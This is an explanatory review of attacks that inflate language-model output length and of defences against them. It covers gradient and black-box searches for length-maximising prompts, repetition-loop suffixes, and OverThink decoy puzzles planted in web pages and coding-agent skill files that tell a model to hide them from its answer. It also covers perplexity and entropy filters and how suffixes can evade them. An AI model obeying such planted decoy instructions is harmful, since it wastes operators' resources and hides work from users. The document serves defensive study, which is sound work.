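# Defending dialogue models against output-length inflation and adversarial perturbations, and when the defences fail

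## How a message can make a reply too long or wrong

A dialogue model, whether a small research chatbot such as DialoGPT or a present-day assistant, is a language model that answers the latest message in a conversation. The wording of a message affects both the content and the length of the reply, and an attacker can exploit either. *Output-length inflation* means making a model generate far more text than the same kind of request normally needs. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, such as a swapped synonym, that roughly preserves its meaning but makes the model behave badly. Some perturbations inflate the reply, while others only make it worse. An attacker can also write an inflating message from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

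Research on attacks that waste computation began with systems other than chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built inputs that maximise the energy and time a neural network needs, and raised the energy consumption of established vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. Attacks on machine translation followed in 2021 and 2022. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how these attacks made minute changes to a sentence that pushed its translation towards the maximum length the system allowed. Chatbots have the same weakness because they generate text in the same way.

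### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on a request into two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, called decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the input for the next. In a dialogue, the input includes the earlier turns as well as the newest message, so an attacker who controls only the newest message controls only part of the input that shapes the reply.

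*PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving several models together, gives the standard formula for the probability of a reply:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here $X$ is the conversation so far, $Y$ is a reply of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of reply tokens before it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

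One entry in that vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, which users never see. The reply ends when the software picks this token or when the reply reaches a maximum length, if the operator has set one. Because the length isn't fixed beforehand, *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) treats the position of the end-of-sequence token as unknown, so how much computation a request will need is also unknown when the server accepts it.

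A simplified calculation shows how strongly reply length depends on the end-of-sequence token. If that token had the same probability $q$ at every step, the average reply would be $1/q$ tokens long. Replies would average 400 tokens at a probability of 1 in 400 and 4,096 tokens at 1 in 4,096, even though the two probabilities differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point. In real models the probability varies, jumping when an answer reaches its natural close, but the calculation explains why an attacker can make a reply much longer by slightly lowering the chance of stopping at each step.

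Each extra token uses about as many computing resources as an ordinary one. The hardware must go through all the model's parameters for every output token, as *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) points out. It must also keep intermediate results for all the text so far, which take up more memory with each token. *ThinkTrap* (2025) therefore describes resource use as roughly linear in output length, and adds that unusually long responses slow down other requests on the same machine.

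A service that generates 50 tokens a second takes 8 seconds to produce a 400-token reply and about 82 seconds to produce a 4,096-token reply. The message that causes the 4,096-token reply may be no longer than the one that causes the 400-token reply.

Most replies to honest users are much shorter than that. In a public 2024 trace of conversation traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, the median reply had 41 tokens and the 99th percentile was 694. At 50 tokens a second, those replies take under a second and about 14 seconds. These figures are a poor guide to reasoning models, though, which generate *reasoning tokens* as working before the visible answer. A long output is weak evidence of an attack because, according to Zhang and colleagues, such models may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3.

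### Wrong answers and expensive answers

Security researchers separate harm to *integrity* from harm to *availability*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform poorly against its intended objectives, and an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other users' timely and reliable access to the service. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive systems such as classifiers, but they fit dialogue well enough. A worse answer is an integrity harm, and a slower or more expensive service is an availability harm.

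A message can make a reply too long or wrong without doing both. A model may give a wrong answer of normal length, which uses no extra resources, or reach the right answer after thousands of unnecessary tokens. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) notes that an attack can drain a system's resources without affecting the accuracy of its output. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, add that attackers often preserve the answer on purpose, so an operator who monitors only answer quality may not notice the attack.

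A single perturbation can make a reply both longer and less accurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* with an attack called DGSlow, which changed at most five words in a message.

Whether an overlong reply is also wrong depends partly on what the extra text contains. Zhang and colleagues distinguish *overthinking*, in which the model stays on task and eventually stops normally but pads its answer or reasoning, from *unbounded drift*, in which the model loses the task, falls into loops or fails to stop. Overthinking is mainly an availability problem, while drift usually spoils the answer as well, since a reply that repeats itself up to the length limit is of little use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some cases begin as overthinking and turn into drift.

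Overlong replies take up providers' capacity and raise their computing bills. Users wait longer, and those who pay by the token are charged more. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as an example of the same strain without an attacker. They say heavy traffic, together with an underestimate of the cost of its reasoning, saturated capacity and disrupted the service. Their source is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the episode is better as an illustration than as evidence.

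### Many requests, or a few expensive ones

Output-length inflation is a denial-of-service attack that makes each request take more work to process. Gu and colleagues compare it to attacks on regular expressions, in which a short string forces a pattern-matching routine through an enormous number of steps. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the target runs out of bandwidth or connections. The operator responds by limiting request rates, filtering traffic and buying spare capacity. Filters that check rate and size often miss output-length inflation because the request is well formed and of normal size.

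A limit on the number of requests still helps, but less than it appears to, because it does not restrict the length of each reply. Suppose a service allows each user ten requests a minute. Ten ordinary requests with 400-token replies generate 4,000 tokens, while ten with replies inflated to 4,096 tokens generate 40,960 within the same limit. An attacker with many accounts can also get around the limit by sending inflated requests from each one. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, covers both floods of repeated requests and single resource-intensive queries. It also describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up costs that the victim cannot sustain, even if the service stays up.

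The usual measure of leverage is the *amplification factor*: the tokens generated under attack divided by the tokens generated for a comparable honest request. Gu and colleagues give a general version, which for tokens reads

$$AF(x^{\text{adv}}) = \frac{N(x^{\text{adv}})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{B}} N(x_0)}$$

where $N$ counts generated tokens, $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the attack request, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of honest requests that match it in task, model, settings and hardware. When the attacker has modified an existing honest message, the output for the unmodified message serves as the denominator.

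The choice of denominator can make an attack look ten times stronger. A 4,096-token reply has a factor of about 10 against a 400-token baseline and about 100 against the Azure median of 41, although the server does the same work in both cases. Gu and colleagues want researchers to fix the honest set in advance and to report the baseline itself when it is very small. They also warn that ten times the tokens may not take ten times as long, because moving data through memory and grouping requests on the hardware also affect timing. A large factor does not by itself mean that a service will fail, since that also depends on its spare capacity, its existing limits and how much its users share.

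Most studies don't report how much effort an attack takes. An attacker may need hours of computation to find one effective message and then reuse it with a single request each time, or may have to repeat the search for every message. The amplification factor can be the same in both cases even though the threat is very different, so Gu and colleagues ask researchers to report the attacker's effort as well.

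### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

The obvious attacker is a user, and *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) names malicious users and business competitors who want to burden a provider. The user can also be the victim, for example when they ask a model to summarise a document or work on a code repository in which someone else has planted text that prolongs the reply. The paper also mentions untrustworthy intermediaries that resell access to a model and can alter a request on its way. The user then pays for the extra tokens.

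An attacker can tamper with a model before any conversation starts. *BenchOverflow* (2026) describes attacks with *poisoned training data*, in which planted examples suppress the end-of-sequence token so that the model generates text indefinitely. The fault persists across conversations, and in some versions it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues describe a rarer attack that alters the model's stored weights directly.

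How much the route matters depends on the defence. A filter that inspects the user's message will miss harmful text in a retrieved web page or a fault in the model's weights, whereas a limit on generated tokens applies whatever made the reply too long.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A *white-box* attacker has its weights and gradients, and can use the gradients to find which changes to the input would most reduce the model's chance of stopping. This access is realistic for services that use models whose weights anyone can download. A *black-box* attacker sees only the replies, but can try many messages and measure the length of each reply, or develop an attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that every customer has. It places grey-box attacks between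 the two, with an attacker who might know the model's architecture but not its weights.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. A *fixed attack* is designed without regard to the defence under test. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against both it and the model. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category, but separating knowledge of the model from knowledge of the defence is clearer, because a person with no access to the weights can still learn that a service rejects garbled text and write fluent text instead.

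### What a defence must show

NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that developers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work in practice. The evidence for a defence is therefore its test results.

- **How much harm did the defence prevent?** The answer has to cover quality as well as length. Cutting every reply off at 400 tokens bounds the cost of an attack, but it does nothing for a user whose answer was wrong from the first line.
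- **How many honest requests did it spoil?** For a detector, the relevant figure is the *false positive rate*, the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million honest requests a day turns away 10,000 of them. Other defences spoil requests less visibly, by cutting an answer short or by changing what the user asked.
- **What did the defence itself cost?** A second model that checks every message adds computation and delay to all traffic, including on days when nobody attacks.
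- **What did the attacker in the test know?** Success against a fixed attack shows that the defence stops that attack. It leaves open what would happen once the attacker learned of the defence and changed tactics.

Tests on single requests are not enough to answer the first two questions for a shared service, because much of the damage falls on other people's requests waiting in the queue. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring how long honest users wait during an attack, including the slowest 5% and 1% of requests, and how much useful work the system still completes. A convenient summary is *benign throughput*, the number of honest requests the system completes per unit of time during an attack.

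People have proposed five defences: screening out abnormal requests, rewriting requests before the model reads them, training the model to resist, limiting how much work a request can cause, and monitoring generation while rationing server capacity. OWASP's list of mitigations has counterparts to four of these, including input validation, adversarial training, timeouts and monitoring resource use, but it does not mention rewriting.

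## The attacks that defences have to meet

Li and colleagues designed DGSlow for an attacker who controls only the newest message. In their setting, the model also receives the earlier turns and a persona, a few sentences about the character it plays. Because so much of the input stays the same, replacing a word with a synonym rarely does much damage. They noticed that wording which lengthens a reply also tends to make it less relevant, so they built an attack that aims for both.

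### Five words in a short chat

DGSlow searches for a message that draws a long reply and makes the expected reply unlikely. It ranks each candidate message $\hat{x}$ by

$$\text{score}(\hat{x}) = \frac{N(\hat{x})}{C(\hat{x})}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the model's reply. $C$ is the model's confidence in a reference reply from the dataset, which is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to that reply's tokens. The attack is white-box: gradients show which words have the most influence on length and accuracy, and a second language model suggests replacements that fit the sentence.

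The rewritten message has to stay close to the original. It can have at most five changed words and no new grammatical errors. A separate model turns both messages into vectors, and their cosine similarity must exceed 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The averages in the experiments were between 0.81 and 0.93.

Li and colleagues attacked small versions of three language models, DialoGPT, BART and T5, using 100 conversations from each of four dialogue datasets. Replies became about 1.6 to 2.6 times as long. On Blended Skill Talk, a dataset of casual conversation, DialoGPT's average reply grew from 16.05 to 25.54 tokens, and the attack had a success rate of 71.43%. The attack had its highest success rate, 98.36%, against BART on a dataset of emotional conversations, where replies grew from 14.69 to 34.28 tokens.

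Those success rates are easy to misread, because they don't measure length at all. An attack succeeds if the message passes the similarity test and

$$M(y) - M(\hat{y}) > 0$$

where $y$ is the reply to the original message, $\hat{y}$ is the reply under attack, and $M$ averages three standard scores of overlap with the reference reply. Any fall in the average counts, however small. An older attack that the team ran for comparison shortened DialoGPT's replies on another dataset from 15.22 to 11.35 tokens and still had a success rate of 53.33%.

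Overlap with a reference is also a crude test of quality. In one printed conversation, the user describes how to cook salmon. The model originally replies that it isn't a big fan of fish, but under attack it asks about side dishes and suggests asparagus. Li and colleagues present the second reply as an example of lengthy, irrelevant output, though most people would probably prefer it to the first.

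Attack success rates give better evidence that length and quality are connected. On DialoGPT and Blended Skill Talk, four attacks designed only to make responses inaccurate succeeded 30% to 39% of the time. An attack adapted from translation to dialogue, and designed only to make responses longer, succeeded 55% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since extra words tend to reduce the overlap with a short reference even when they make sense.

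Li and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggested that adversarial training and input denoising (cleaning up the message before the model reads it) might help.

DGSlow is now mainly of historical interest. It added nine or ten tokens to DialoGPT's replies, which would take about a fifth of a second to generate at 50 tokens a second. Newer models also tend to cope better with small changes in wording, and most later attackers stopped trying to stay close to an honest message. Some send garbled strings, and others send fluent requests for an enormous answer. Attackers can also use text that triggers repetition, or hide a puzzle in a document that the model will read. These differences matter because a defence that inspects requests can judge them only by their visible text.

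### Garbled strings

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search uses a model's gradients to find token swaps that push the model towards a chosen output. GCG-DoS applies this kind of search to denial of service. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose target is a reply that opens with one phrase repeated many times, which the model may then keep repeating. The paper criticises the method for depending so heavily on that opening. It does not include GCG-DoS in its measurements, so it gives no output length to compare with those for its own attack, Engorgio.

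Engorgio searches for a prompt that lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position, without aiming for any particular reply. A second objective favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so that a prompt of 32 tokens can steer a continuation of thousands. The search doesn't require the prompt to make sense to a person.

Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio on 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Six were base models, which continue the text they receive, and seven had further training to follow instructions. Engorgio raised the average length for the base model LLaMA-30B from 622 to 2,019 tokens, with a limit of 2,048. For Koala, an instruction-following model, the average rose from 358 to its limit of 1,024. These counts appear to include the 32-token prompt.

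The paper summarises its results as outputs roughly 2 to 13 times the normal length, but some results fall below that range. LLaMA-2-7B's output grew only from 819 to 1,024 tokens, because the model was already reaching the limit on 69% of ordinary requests.

The attack is also sensitive to temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Under attack, StableLM averaged 1,022 tokens at a temperature of 0.1 and 514 at 0.7. Adding a plain-language request for a longer answer raised the average at 0.7 to 885.

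Engorgio did much worse when Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 12 chat models in *LoopLLM*, producing outputs only 1.1 to 2 times the normal length. They suspect that Engorgio suits text completion better than dialogue, where a chat template (a fixed set of markers) separates the user's words from the model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues also put their prompts inside templates when they attacked instruction-following models. A difference in sampling temperature could account for some of the gap.

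An attacker can find such strings without the model's weights. The method in *ThinkTrap* submits 20-token prompts, measures the length of each reply, and uses those lengths to choose the next prompts. To keep this manageable, it searches over a small set of numbers that a fixed formula converts into tokens. The search rewards only length, so the winning prompts need not read like sentences.

The targets were eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with replies limited to 4,096 tokens. For four of them, a search of about 10,000 tokens found a prompt that drew a reply of more than 4,000 tokens. At mid-2025 prices, that search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other models took up to 100,000 tokens. Reply length is reported only as a share of the 4,096-token limit, with no matching set of honest requests, so an amplification factor can't be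 calculated from the results.

Prompts that worked on one model often failed on others. Those made for a small Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, but worked much better on models with different architectures that had been fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data. *ThinkTrap* therefore attributes the weakness to the fine-tuning rather than the architecture.

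### Fluent requests for a great deal of work

A request can also use a lot of computation because it asks for a lot. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack called AutoDoS, in which one language model breaks a broad question into many sub-questions, then revises the surrounding wording according to how fully the target answers them. The request also contains a misleading cue that makes the expected answer look short. It reads like a long, thorough assignment, and the attacker needs only the target's replies to produce it.

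The team tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the main tests, replies ran to the output limit, which was 16,384 tokens for the GPT models and 8,192 for most of the others. The results section reports that these replies were more than 7 times the normal length, and 8 to 10 times for the GPT models. The introduction reports an increase of 2,000%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The paper's most prominent number, 250, measures the slowdown of a simulated service, not the increase in tokens.

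AutoDoS prompts transferred well between models, though with some odd failures. A prompt refined against DeepSeek drew 8,192 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen but only 2,019 from the 14-billion-parameter one.

It is debatable whether AutoDoS inflates output length. Its inflation factor of 7 to 10 comes from a comparison with honest everyday benchmark requests, such as medical questions, school mathematics and coding tasks. But a student who wanted a complete study guide might send a similar list of sub-questions and welcome an 8,000-token reply. The factor would be close to 1 if AutoDoS were compared with an honest request for the same list of answers.

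ReasoningBomb makes a model generate extra reasoning tokens rather than a longer answer. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested it on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found only a small effect. Average reasoning rose from about 920 to 1,100 tokens, which the paper reports as a factor of 1.12, although the rounded averages give 1.2. The paper's own attack reached a factor of 14.6 in the same test. This comparison is weak evidence against ReasoningBomb, because researchers who rerun a competing attack may not tune it as carefully as its inventors would.

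### Text that sets off repetition

Language models are prone to loops. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation. The LoopLLM attack exploits this. Li and colleagues measured the effect with entropy, which expresses how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 99% and one other token has the remaining 1%, $H$ is about 0.06 with natural logarithms. When the researchers repeated a short phrase more than three times in the input to a text-completion model, entropy soon fell below 0.05. The model then gave almost all the probability to a single token at each step, leaving almost none for the end-of-sequence token.

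Chat models are harder to push into a loop. Up to 50 repetitions in the user's message had little effect, probably because the chat template marks that text as the user's, but a few repetitions in the model's own turn were enough to start a loop. LoopLLM therefore adds a 30-token suffix to an ordinary request and uses gradients to adjust it until the model begins to reproduce the pattern in its reply. The model's own output then keeps the loop going, with little further effect from the suffix.

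This worked far better than suppressing the end-of-sequence token. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 353 tokens on 100 honest requests and 3,892 with the suffix, about 11 times as many. Repeating a single token was usually more effective than repeating a five-token phrase, which averaged 3,398 tokens.

Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial models without access to their weights, using suffixes developed on two sizes of Llama 3. These attacks were weaker than those that use the target's weights, but they still more than doubled the average output length. DeepSeek-V3's average rose from 341 to 927 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 437 to 894. DeepSeek-V3 reached the 2,048-token limit on 43% of the prompts, and Gemini reached it on 37%.

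### Puzzles hidden in documents

In the OverThink attack, Kumar and colleagues left the user's question unchanged and planted decoy problems in material that a reasoning model reads to answer it, such as a web page or a code repository. The planted text prompts the model to solve the decoys but keep any sign of them out of its answer. The user sees a normal reply, and the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning.

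Models can use more reasoning tokens on problems that people find easier. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep verifying its work and starting again, and that a model is less likely to continue when it can't check its progress.

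The attack comes in two forms. One is a general passage that fits into any document, so it is easy to plant widely. The other ties the decoy to the subject of a particular page, so that the page seems to depend on it. The team tested the general form on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, using factual questions and longer stories that require several steps of inference. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5 went from 560 to 3,610 reasoning tokens. On one of the story tasks, DeepSeek-R1's count rose only from 440 to 600.

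Kumar and colleagues' claim that the answers remain correct is roughly true. Accuracy usually moved by a few percentage points, but on murder mysteries Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% while Gemini 2.5 rose from 58% to 66%. With around 50 questions in each story task, some of this variation is probably noise. The strongest form of the attack harmed the answers more clearly. It made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 23 times as long on factual questions, but accuracy dropped from 90% to 80% and traces of the decoy appeared in some answers.

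Coding agents read files and write programs with little supervision. Decoys in their skill files, which hold instructions for particular tasks, increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode. All three agents still passed every unit test. The abstract gives a maximum factor of 17 for coding agents, but the highest figure in the detailed results is 12.7. Decoy details in images increased reasoning by a factor of at most 2.7.

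Newer models have not become more resistant. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used 3,900, while Claude 3.7 used 1,710.

### Why the factors don't line up

A ranking of these attacks by amplification factor, from DGSlow at about 2 to OverThink at 46, would mostly reflect how each team set up its tests. The table pairs results for the same attack under different conditions.

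| Attack and target | Tokens, honest request | Tokens under attack | Output limit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio on Samantha | 232 | 944 | 1,024 | 4.1 |
| Engorgio on Samantha | 314 | 3,952 | 4,096 | 12.6 |
| LoopLLM on Llama 3 3B | 270 | 982 | 1,024 | 3.6 |
| LoopLLM on Llama 2 13B | 298 | 7,439 | 8,192 | 25 |
| OverThink on o1, FreshQA questions | 570 | 7,150 | not given | 13 |
| OverThink on o1, SQuAD questions | 160 | 7,440 | not given | 46 |

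An effective attack runs into the output limit, so the limit sets a ceiling on the factor. If honest replies average $N_0$ tokens and the limit is $L$, then

$$AF \le \frac{L}{N_0}$$

LoopLLM could lengthen outputs by a factor of at most 3.8 on the smaller Llama model and 27.5 on the larger one. It used 96% of the available length on the smaller model and 91% on the larger, so by that measure it worked slightly better on the smaller model, even though its inflation factor there was seven times lower. Engorgio's two results come from the same model and differ mostly because one used a higher output limit.

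The OverThink rows differ because their baselines differ. Without an attack, SQuAD questions, which ask about a short passage, needed less than a third as much reasoning as FreshQA questions, but the totals under attack were almost the same.

Researchers also count different tokens. OverThink's factors cover only reasoning tokens, which can understate the increase in output for an agent that also writes files. In Claude Code, a decoy puzzle in a skill file multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8. It multiplied other output by 4.2, from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, because the agent wrote extra files to solve the puzzle.

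Success rates are also hard to compare because the papers define success differently. DGSlow counts any drop in quality as a success. Engorgio reports the share of replies that reach the length limit. LoopLLM reports the share of prompts that reach the limit in more than two of 16 attempts, so a prompt can count as a success even if most of its attempts fail.

Different teams can get opposite results from the same attacks on the same model. Dong and colleagues, who developed Engorgio, and Li and colleagues, who developed LoopLLM, both tested Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with Engorgio and with LLMEffiChecker, an attack that makes small edits in the manner of DGSlow. Dong and colleagues got 789 tokens from Engorgio and 273 from LLMEffiChecker, while Li and colleagues got 285 and 815. Dong and colleagues limited output to 1,024 tokens and averaged three versions of LLMEffiChecker,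 whereas Li and colleagues set the limit at 2,048 and used only the strongest version. Those differences might explain the gap for LLMEffiChecker, but a higher limit can't explain why Engorgio did so much worse in Li and colleagues' test. Each team also found that its own attack did better, with Engorgio beating LLMEffiChecker in the first study and LoopLLM beating both in the second.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. LoopLLM achieved its factor of 25 with a suffix tuned on the target model itself, with full access to its weights. OverThink achieved its factors on o1 by only sending text and observing the results. With similarly limited access to commercial models, LoopLLM achieved factors of 2.7 and 2.0, although the 2,048-token limit in those tests would have kept them below 6.1 and 4.7 in any case.

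## The case for screening out abnormal requests

Many of these attacks come from an automated search that is not required to produce text a person would write. Engorgio's prompts, for instance, are jumbles of unrelated words, code fragments and letters from several alphabets. Advocates of screening argue that a service can recognise such a message and refuse it before generating anything.

Screening is attractive because reading a message takes much less computation than answering it at length. Most screens also leave the main model unchanged, so an operator can add one without retraining.

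### How a perplexity filter works

The best-known screen measures *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. For a message $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text scores low and garbled text scores high. The scoring model can be far smaller than the model it protects, and researchers often use GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

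To set a threshold, the operator scores a large sample of honest messages and picks a value that few of them exceed. A threshold at the 99th percentile gives a false positive rate of 1%, as long as future traffic resembles the sample. The threshold is valid only for the model that produced the scores, because perplexities from different models aren't comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out.

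*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that perplexity almost perfectly separated 128 strings made by a GCG-based method from real messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The strings were fingerprints, secret queries that help a model's owner recognise a stolen copy, and the filter was meant to help a thief refuse them. The result still supports screening, but only against strings that were not designed to have low perplexity.

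A long honest message can hide a garbled suffix from the filter. Suppose a message has 180 ordinary tokens, with an average negative log probability of 3, followed by 20 garbled tokens with an average of 8. Its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{200}\right) = \exp(3.5) \approx 33$$

The ordinary part alone would score about 20, so the suffix raises the score only slightly, and the message would pass a threshold of 100. But a ten-token window entirely within the suffix has a perplexity of $\exp(8)$, or about 2,980. A windowed filter, one of the defences in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), can catch the suffix because it flags a message if any short stretch of it scores too high.

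Checking a message in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. A 200-token message contains 20 separate ten-token windows. If each honest window independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would flag about 10% of honest messages of that length. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the highest-scoring window in each message, or an equivalent test on complete texts. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for the related problem of detecting manipulated model responses. It chose a threshold for ten-token windows that flagged at most 5% of unmanipulated responses.

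Newer detectors use more of the information in the sequence. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual adversarial tokens instead of giving the message a single score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sustained rise in entropy, the scoring model's uncertainty about each next token. They first measure the normal level on the service's fixed system prompt, then keep a running total known as a CUSUM, which in its standard form is

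$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + z_i - k)$$

where $z_i$ is the entropy at token $i$, in standard deviations above normal, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $k = 0.5$, a single spike of 3 raises the total to 2.5, and it soon falls back to zero if the following tokens are normal. Twenty tokens that are each just one standard deviation above normal raise it to 10. An alarm set at 5 would ignore the spike and catch the sustained rise.

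Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed this detector for jailbreak suffixes, which push a model into giving answers it should refuse. They assume the attacker can already make the suffix look fluent, a stronger opponent than most perplexity filters have faced. Length-inflating prompts may not cause the same steady rise.

### The early evidence for perplexity

Perplexity filters for chatbots became popular in 2023 as a response to GCG jailbreaks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with the attack's public code and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and every prompt they counted as a real attack scored above 200.

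They compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including instructions, reading-comprehension questions and conversations with GPT-4. Most prompts in proper English scored low, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were common for single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

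Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. The GCG attack adds a long suffix to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short, so length helped to separate them. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

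Alon and Kamfonas don't tabulate false positives among honest prompts, but their classifier's F2 score and detection counts imply only one or two among the roughly 26,000 honest prompts in the test set. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a simple threshold of 1,000.

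The result is impressive, but the test conditions favoured the defence. The non-adversarial test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data from real conversations would have been better. They also ran the attack with its default settings, which were not designed to avoid a filter.

GCG starts from a row of 20 exclamation marks. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts still ending in that row had a perplexity below 18, because repetition is easy to predict. They reasonably set these prompts aside as harmless, but LoopLLM also relies on repeated tokens to inflate output length, and its suffixes might pass a filter that looks only for high perplexity.

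### Perplexity against length inflation

Dong and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on their own Engorgio prompts. For comparison, they took 400 instructions of similar length from a public dataset and translated each into nine other languages, for a total of 4,000 legitimate requests. Some of these had higher perplexity than the attack prompts, so a filter strict enough to catch the attacks would also have refused 4.3% of the legitimate requests on Samantha, 7.6% on Orca, 10.3% on Alpaca and 18.6% on Vicuna.

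Even at the best of these rates, the filter would block 43,000 requests a day on a service that receives a million. Engorgio also did not try to evade the filter, although one of its objectives already favours text to which the model assigns high probability.

However, the test was hard for the filter. Nine in ten of the honest requests were machine translations, a far higher share than many services would see, and a separate threshold for each language might reduce the false positives. Matching the requests by length also removed length as a signal, the second feature Alon and Kamfonas had relied on. This was fair, since an Engorgio prompt has only 32 tokens and doesn't need a longer message to carry it, but it means the near-perfect results on GCG jailbreaks don't transfer to this attack.

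Perplexity is generally unreliable for short messages. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexity scores for three short sentences: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo alone would push an honest message over 997, Alon and Kamfonas's best simple threshold. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning but leaves the score well below the threshold, so perplexity is also a poor way to detect attacks that swap one real word for another.

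### Looking for rare words

Attacks that replace words often leave unusual synonyms in the text, because they need them to change a model's behaviour without changing the meaning. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), using attacks on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For one attack on the IMDb dataset, the average natural logarithm of word frequency fell from 6.9 for the original words to 4.4 for their replacements, so the replacements were typically about 12 times rarer.

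Their detector, FGWS, replaces each rare word with the most frequent word of similar meaning that it can find. It then runs the classifier on both versions and flags the message if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

where $X$ is the message as received, $X'$ is the version with common words, $y$ is the label that the classifier gave to $X$, and $f(\cdot)_y$ is its confidence in that label. The threshold $\gamma$ controls the false positive rate. An honest review with an unusual word should get much the same label either way, so rarity alone doesn't trigger an alarm.

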